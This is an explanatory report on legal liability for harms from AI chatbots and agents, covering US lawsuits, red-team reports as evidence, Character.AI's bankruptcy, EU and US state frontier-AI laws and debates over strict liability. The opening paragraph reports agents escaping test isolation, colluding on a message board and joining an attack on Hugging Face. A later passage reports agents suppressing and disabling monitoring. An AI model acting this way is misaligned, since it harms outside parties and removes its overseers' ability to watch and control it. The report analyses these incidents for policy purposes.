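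Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, following the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. These claims concern what agents did to an outside company during a test, not what a chatbot told a user, so a ruling on them may do little to help someone like the companion app's user.

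### Red-team reports as evidence

Before a trial, each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. A developer may have to hand over red-team reports, triage notes, classifier logs and messages about whether to launch. A non-disclosure agreement with an outside tester doesn't normally prevent this. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, for example, allowed disclosure where the law required it. Work done at a lawyer's request to prepare for litigation may be protected, but a company usually can't withhold routine safety tests just because it copied a lawyer on emails about them.

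These records are most valuable to a plaintiff as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a model's text. These concerns may have shown good judgement at the time, but Garcia used them as part of her argument that Google knew what this kind of chatbot could do.

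The Raines rely on records of both testing and use. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o to a single week so that it could launch before a rival. If that is true, the test schedule would support their case even if the tests found nothing. The 377 flagged messages would be evidence about one specific user, which is much stronger than evidence that some users were at risk.

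In August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died, OpenAI published a post about safeguards weakening in long conversations. The post can't prove what the company knew when he died, though internal reports from before his death might. A plaintiff suing over a death in 2026 could use the post itself to show what OpenAI knew.

The same records can help the defendant. In a negligence case, a developer that looked for a flaw, found it, repaired it and tested the repair has good evidence of care. *Walters* is the clearest example among these cases, because OpenAI offered evidence of its efforts to reduce false answers and the plaintiff offered none to rebut it. Records of care help less under strict product liability, although a design's safety record can still help determine whether the product was defective.

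Test results can also help a court decide what reasonable care required. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose tests imply a 2% chance each year that a fault in the companion app will lead to a serious injury, with a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it would be negligent not to make a $20,000 repair that removes the risk. Courts treat the formula as a guide, and P is usually the hardest number to find, but a red team can provide a starting point by reporting how many conversations it tried and how many failed.

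The same report can therefore help either the developer or the plaintiff. Suppose testers wrote in March that the model had stopped mentioning the crisis line in 12 of 40 long conversations. If engineers changed the model in April and found one failure in the next 400 conversations, the developer would want the jury to see the whole file. But the plaintiff would want the jury to see it if a manager had written "not before launch" and nobody returned to the problem. In California, such a note could also support punitive damages, which require clear proof that a company consciously disregarded people's safety or did something comparably bad.

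A company can't avoid liability by never testing, because negligence also covers what it should have known. But as company lawyers presumably know, a plaintiff has less to show a jury if no report exists than if managers ignored one.

In US federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was negligent. California has the same rule for negligence, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. These rules cover the repair but not reports written before the injury, and courts often admit later investigations into what went wrong.

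### Have courts held testers responsible?

None of the cases described here names a red-teamer or an outside evaluator as a defendant. Garcia sued companies and founders, and the states sued OpenAI. In Raine, the nearest example, the parents sued ten unidentified employees, besides OpenAI and Altman, who had allegedly taken part in decisions to bypass safety testing. The parents accused these employees of cutting testing short, not of missing something as testers. These cases are a small sample, so a suit against a tester may exist elsewhere.

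Suits against testers are likely to be rare because testers have much less money than developers, don't decide on releases, and are usually unknown to the injured user. The user would also have to show that the tester owed a duty to strangers as well as to the developer that hired it.

American law does sometimes recognise such a duty. Under a widely followed rule, someone who agrees to provide a service that protects third parties can be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or people rely on the work. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval, allegedly without examining them properly.

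By that reasoning, an evaluator that let a companion app advertise itself as "independently tested and safe for teenagers" would be taking a significant legal risk. An evaluator that reported on 40 short conversations, listed what it had not tested and made no general promise would face much less. A freelance red-teamer who sends findings only to the developer gives the public nothing to rely on.

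### When the developer cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. It had spent $56.1 million on computing since January, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

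Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become unsecured creditors, who are paid only after the costs of the bankruptcy and lenders with security over the company's assets. They share whatever is left in proportion to what they are owed. If $20 million remained for claims of $200 million, a family with a $10 million judgment would receive $1 million. Liability insurance could add to that if the company had bought enough and the policy covered the claim.

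Character.AI's assets drew modest bids at its bankruptcy auction on 1 December. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid of $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, worth more than $32 million in all (Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, less than the company spent on computing in the first eight months of 2026. Both sales still need the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)).

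The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people the app harmed before the sale will generally have to claim against the sale proceeds rather than the new owner, except for any liabilities the buyer takes on. The app could keep earning money from the same models, and the new owner would answer for harm the app causes after the sale.

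Garcia and the other families settled nine months before the bankruptcy. The terms are secret, so it isn't clear how much of the money Character Technologies owed, or whether it had all been paid by October. Google was also a party to the settlement and can easily pay. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may therefore have been worth more to the families than her better-known ruling that the app was a product.

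A solvent defendant may not have to cover an insolvent co-defendant's share of the damages. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million for negligence, with $2 million for financial losses and $8 million for grief and suffering. It finds the bankrupt app maker 70% at fault and the developer of the underlying model 30%. In Florida the developer would generally owe only its own share, $3 million. In California it could have to pay all the financial losses but only 30% of the rest, or $4.4 million in total. In either state, the family would have to seek most of its award from the bankrupt company.

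That situation may become more common. Before it went bankrupt, Character Technologies had started adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. A small company can now launch a companion app without much money, and the developer of the open-weight model it uses may have no contract with the company and may not know the app exists. Garcia accused Google of taking part in the integration of the model into the app, and an open-weight developer would probably argue that it had taken no such part.

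Two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court what they wanted from any buyer, including proper age checks, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states pointed out that a new owner could reverse this. The states and the company had negotiated before the filing but had not reached an agreement.

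The standard contract the company drew up for buyers in November contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company has since said that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer, and that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety standards. The court could still write conditions into the order approving the sale. An enforceable order to keep the crisis safeguards would help people who use the app in 2027 more than a large judgment against a company with no assets left.

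## Duties that statutes and codes place on developers and testers

Legislators in Europe and three American states require the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks, publish summaries of their tests and report serious incidents. Two of these sets of rules also require outside scrutiny. Unlike liability in a lawsuit, these duties apply even if no one has been harmed. From 9 December 2026, a revised European directive will also make it easier for people injured by defective software to claim compensation.

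### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must report serious incidents and evaluate their models, including by red-teaming them, but they may do the testing themselves.

The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2025) described itself as the first American AI company to announce that it would sign. Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused.

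Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the Code's full assessment, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

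The first exception could cover many releases, since developers now replace their models every few months. The developer makes the initial judgement that the new model is similar enough, but has to justify that judgement to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation mainly concerns attempts to sway large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the list does not clearly require them to test how a model treats one despairing user across a conversation of 300 messages.

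The Code's incident reports cover much more. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause. A single death is enough, so the developer of the model behind the companion app might have to report a user's suicide even though it never had a duty to run the test that could have prevented it. The developer would first have to learn of the death, and the app's maker is more likely to hear of it.

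Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can from August 2026 fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Software under the revised Product Liability Directive

Europe's existing product liability rules date from a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Claims over GPT-6.2, released in November, would normally fall under the old rules, although a substantial later modification can make a model count as a new product.

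Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health but not financial loss alone or a damaged reputation, so the directive would not have helped Jake Moffatt or Mark Walters.

In Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* that its terms prohibited the conversations would therefore be weak there too.

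The directive's rules on evidence may matter more than its definition of a product. Many European courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. European claimants could therefore obtain red-team reports that would previously have stayed in the developer's files.

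Developers still have several defences. A developer can argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, unless the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence. This second defence depends on what anyone could have known, so each published warning about long conversations weakens it, even for developers that never read the warning.

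In the companion-app case, the user's family could claim against the app's maker and, if the model itself was defective, against the model's developer as the maker of a component. The developer would not be liable if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. If both were liable, each would owe the family the full amount, so the family could recover everything from the developer if the app's maker had gone bankrupt.

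### Three American laws on catastrophic risk

California became the first American state to regulate frontier developers with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. The bill originally differed in kind from California's law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 bring the two into line. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

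The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though California and New York apparently allow them to report no outside involvement.

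| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Some employees | None | Some employees |
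| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum, as summarized by the bill tracker BillTrack50, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines.

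In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That fairly describes the core of the law, which even lets a developer weaken its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. But California now requires developers to follow their own plans, which no law aimed at such plans did before 2026.

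Incident reports may tell the public very little. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have to decide whether its agents met that test. Any report it filed would be exempt from California's public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on such incidents. The first, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

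### The yearly audit in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the independent audit as the main way Illinois goes beyond California and New York. Both states had considered one. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give auditors time to develop. In New York, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), legislators dropped the audit requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

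From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

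An Illinois developer can replace an auditor it dislikes, but it has to hire another. This requirement solves one problem with voluntary evaluators, whom a developer can stop inviting.

The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. A company whose framework never mentioned long conversations could pass without testing any. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for frontier models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems before frontier models appeared. Auditors will have until 2028 to agree on better standards.

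The law also lets the attorney general ask for the report, but "with redactions", so an official who suspects that a company has hidden too much may struggle to check. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

### Whether a tester owes the public anything

Illinois comes closest to placing a duty on a tester. Its law specifies how the auditor must work and what the report must contain, but the penalties apply only to developers. A careless audit might even lead to a fine for the developer, because the state can fine a company that fails to have the audit performed as the law requires. The EU Code binds the developers that sign it, and evaluators are not signatories. The Product Liability Directive's list of businesses that can be liable includes manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not testers.

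An evaluator could still face an ordinary negligence claim, as the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* did over its seal of approval. The Illinois General Assembly preserved such claims with a clause stating that the new duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law. New York's law contains the same clause.

That clause also means that a developer keeps its own duties after hiring a tester. If an auditor approves a developer's procedures in March and the model helps someone build a weapon in June, the audit is evidence of care, but it doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. The European directive is stricter, because a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, even if it contributed to the injury.

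Under an unusual provision of New York's law, a large developer remains free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer could try to blame a deployer, a criminal user or an evaluator that missed a flaw. The provision only preserves the argument, so a court would still have to decide whether the blamed party owed a duty and broke it. Even so, the provision gives evaluators another reason to record the limits of their work.

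### Everyday harm and the fifty-person threshold

All three American laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

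Suppose the companion app encouraged 60 users to harm themselves in a year, and all of them were seriously injured. That is more than 50 people, but they were injured after 60 separate conversations rather than in one incident, and encouraging self-harm fits none of the three categories. A single death can count as a critical safety incident, but only if it has certain causes, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control. These laws would not require the developer to test for the app's failure, report the injuries or mention them in a transparency report.

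States that want to act on such harms have therefore turned to older law. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman relies on deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and the surrender of profits. For a product that millions of people use, these penalties could soon add up to more than SB 53's maximum fine.

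General law can be more useful than SB 53, even against risks that SB 53 covers. According to Boone, California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in alleges public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety. The attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Neither remedy depends on proving that more than 50 people were in danger. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

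Newer laws regulate chatbots themselves. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring suicidal users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This law fits the invented companion app far better than SB 53 does, and its duty falls on the deployer. New York has a similar law for AI companions.

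But a company can have a protocol that stops working after 300 messages. SB 243 doesn't require an outsider to test the protocol, and it places no duty on the firm that trained the underlying model unless that firm also operates the chatbot. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was broader as introduced. Large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers would have to publish and follow a child protection plan, and members of the public could report safety incidents involving chatbots.

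### Protection for employees and for outside researchers

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report danger, or to silence them by contract. These are employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law in question. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Illinois requires them to update the person who reported every month and to share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

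A psychologist who tests a chatbot's answers about self-harm may not be a covered employee. Even if she is, her warning about those answers would be protected under the frontier law only if the company had also broken that law, for instance by lying about its framework. Otherwise, she would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which Illinois expressly leaves in place. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general law for every kind of report.

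Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Covered employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither state lists outside evaluators, so these provisions would not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger, though they could protect a report to the attorney general. This is true whatever happened between OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

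Contracted testers are not employees, so the American provisions do not restrict their non-disclosure agreements. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees. A red-teamer who learned through a contract that a developer was hiding serious incidents could report it to the authorities with legal protection. Someone who found a flaw through an ordinary account at home would not be protected, because the directive covers only information that people acquire through their work.

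The three American laws give external researchers a way to report incidents, but little else. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's. These laws don't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account or suing the researcher for breaching its terms.

The EU Code has the most extensive provisions on independent evaluation. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal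 data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances require longer.

This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, with a shorter wait than the customary 90 days. But it covers only systemic risks, and only evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria. A researcher who applied to study how chatbots respond to suicidal users could be turned down because the subject is outside the programme, and would then have to test through an ordinary account under the ordinary terms.

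## Arguments over who should answer for remaining harm

The American frontier laws require developers to publish plans and report incidents, but they leave open who should pay when a model injures someone. Some legislators and lawyers want the developer to pay however careful it was. Others would excuse a developer that tested properly, or split the cost among the developer, its customers and perhaps the people who tested the model. Insurance or a compensation fund could cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

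### The Senate debate of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face brought this argument to the US Senate, where Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that attack other people's computers. Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

That slogan describes strict liability, but Hawley's legislation is milder. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the day before the hearing, Hawley announced a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that never thought to test very long conversations might be negligent but wouldn't be reckless.

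The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, uses a third standard. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability for an agent's hacking if the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is close to negligence, and under it a developer with reasonable safeguards could avoid liability for damage its agent caused.

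Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin had introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over harm those systems cause. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

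The AI LEAD Act combines two standards of liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a clause on developers' "failure to exercise reasonable care", while Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists strict liability among the other claims a developer could face. A family that couldn't prove carelessness might still win by proving the product was defective.

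In the House, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan followed with a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hugging Face is one example, since it was harmed by agents it was not using.

### Strict liability for developers

One argument for strict liability is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents the rule as a way to shift risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. In *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, likewise wants accountability "where it belongs — on the AI companies themselves".

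Another argument is that care isn't enough to make some activities safe. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must in many places pay for any injury it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful. American law calls such activities ultrahazardous and applies strict liability to them. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks advanced AI qualifies because its makers say their models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect.

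OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like GPT-6 Astra. Porcaro argues that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher new research to decide what reasonable care required.

Porcaro doesn't expect courts to accept the argument easily, since they have usually applied this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, not stolen data. The companion app's user did suffer physical harm, but a claim on the user's behalf would face a different obstacle, because the usual American test also requires an ultrahazardous activity to be uncommon, and talking to a chatbot no longer is. A legislature could remove both obstacles by writing a new rule.

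It is harder to remove the need to prove causation by law than the need to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the user's family would still have to prove that the chatbot's answers caused the injury. That can be harder after a suicide than after a break-in, where computer logs may show exactly what an agent did, because two honest psychiatrists can read the same conversation and disagree about its effect. Strict liability would therefore give the least help to some of the families now suing.

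The version senators heard would probably not cover those families. According to Liu, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested the rule for cases in which an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the proposal on injury and death as applying to cyber incidents. It would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers but not a chatbot that encouraged a patient's despair.

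### Negligence, with testing as a defence

Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) wants Congress to place a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. They would have to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and show their care by testing for such harm and publishing the results. A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

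This gives developers a direct reward for testing, but somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. A judge who knows little about language models may simply go by what other developers do. If they all test only short conversations, a company that did the same would look careful.

Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Learned Hand held the owners responsible because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. An injured user relying on that precedent would need evidence that a better test existed and that the developer could have afforded it. Published evaluations would help, since a plaintiff could point to a competitor that had run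 the test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is probably too optimistic about what companies would discover under a legal duty to test. It cites an October 2026 finding by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, and suggests that this duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the risk before release. But OpenAI had described much the same weakness in August 2025. The duty would be more useful for making the company fix a known problem, because a court could ask why it had released the product anyway.

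### A worked example

An invented case helps compare the two rules. A developer is about to release a model that could cause one loss of $100 million. It can reduce the probability of that loss by paying for more testing. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by $100 million.

| Spent on testing | Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
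| $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m |
| $4m | 2% | $2m | $6m |
| $9m | 1% | $1m | $10m |

Spending $4 million is best for everyone together and brings the total cost to $6 million. Spending another $5 million would avoid only $1 million of expected loss. But the developer will choose whatever costs it least, which depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the developer spends on testing | Developer's total expected cost | Loss left with victims |
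|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4m | $6m | $0 |
| Negligence, courts require $4m of testing | $4m | $4m | $2m |
| Negligence, courts accept an industry custom of $2m | $2m | $2m | $5m |
| Strict liability, but the developer can pay only $20m | $0 | $2m | $8m |

Under strict liability the developer pays for both the testing and the loss, so its cheapest choice is also the best one overall. Under negligence it avoids liability by doing the $4 million of testing that the standard requires. It does the same amount of testing as under strict liability, but the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected loss. If courts accept the cheaper customary level of testing as sufficient, the developer has no reason to do more.

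The last row describes a developer with only $20 million. If it tests nothing, it has a 10% chance of losing all of that, an expected cost of $2 million. Spending $4 million on testing would reduce the expected loss to $400,000 but bring the total cost to $4.4 million. The developer therefore saves money by not testing, and other people bear the losses it can't cover. A negligence rule also fails here, because meeting the standard costs $4 million and ignoring it costs an expected $2 million.

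Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company with moderate assets. Suppose the developer can pay at most $50 million. Under strict liability, its total cost is $4.5 million if it spends $2 million on testing and $5 million if it spends either nothing or $4 million, so it spends $2 million. Under negligence with the $4 million standard, meeting the standard costs $4 million and frees it from all further liability, so the right amount of testing is its cheapest choice.

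These results depend on several assumptions:

- The developer knows the probabilities and cares only about average cost.
- The testing budget includes the repairs.
- Every victim sues, and courts identify the cause and value the harm correctly.
- Under negligence, courts can tell how much testing the developer did.
- Victims cannot reduce the risk themselves.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about lawsuits. If victims recovered only half their losses on average, because some never sued or could not prove causation, the developer's cheapest choice under strict liability would be $2 million of testing instead of $4 million. Such shortfalls in compensation seem likely for harms such as self-harm, where causation is hard to prove, so even strict liability could leave developers with too little reason to test for them.

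### Sharing the cost with deployers and users

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a business should answer for its AI agents as it does for its human ones. If a company would be liable for its writer's mistaken summary, it should also be liable for its chatbot's. He writes that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies" and would give them a reason to replace people with software they don't have to answer for. His example involves one company, whereas the companion app involves at least two.

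Schneier's rule makes it clear whom a customer can sue, and the Air Canada tribunal reached much the same result. But the rule doesn't settle how the deployer and the developer should divide the damages. If the model was already defective when the companion app's maker received it, making only the app's maker pay would give the developer little reason to fix the model for everyone else.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* describes a more detailed division of liability. The developer is liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If both contributed to the harm, a court may make either pay the full amount. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited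 liability, so a large developer could not use its terms of service to shift all the risk to a small app maker.

A deployer can also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the companion app runs on a free model from a foreign laboratory that ignores the lawsuit, the app's maker would owe whatever the laboratory would have owed, and could then try to recover the money from the laboratory. This gives small companies a good reason to choose a model from a developer that can pay.

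If the deployer has no money, as in Character.AI's bankruptcy, the family could still collect everything from a developer that had contributed to the harm. But if the only fault was an engineer's decision to cut the safety instructions from the app's system prompt, the developer would not be liable and the family might get nothing.

Users' responsibility is harder to determine. The AI LEAD Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI product, even for personal use, which seems to include someone chatting at home. A person who jailbreaks a model to plan an attack should answer for the attack. But a developer might also argue that a suicidal teenager had "intentionally misused" a chatbot whose terms forbid conversations about self-harm. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that a user's foreseeable distress is not misuse.

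Porcaro would go further and let courts hold the company that hosts a model and the person or business that uses it jointly liable for the full harm. This makes sense when someone attacks a stranger, who shouldn't have to work out whether the host or the user was at fault, but not when the user is the victim.

### Innovation and open models

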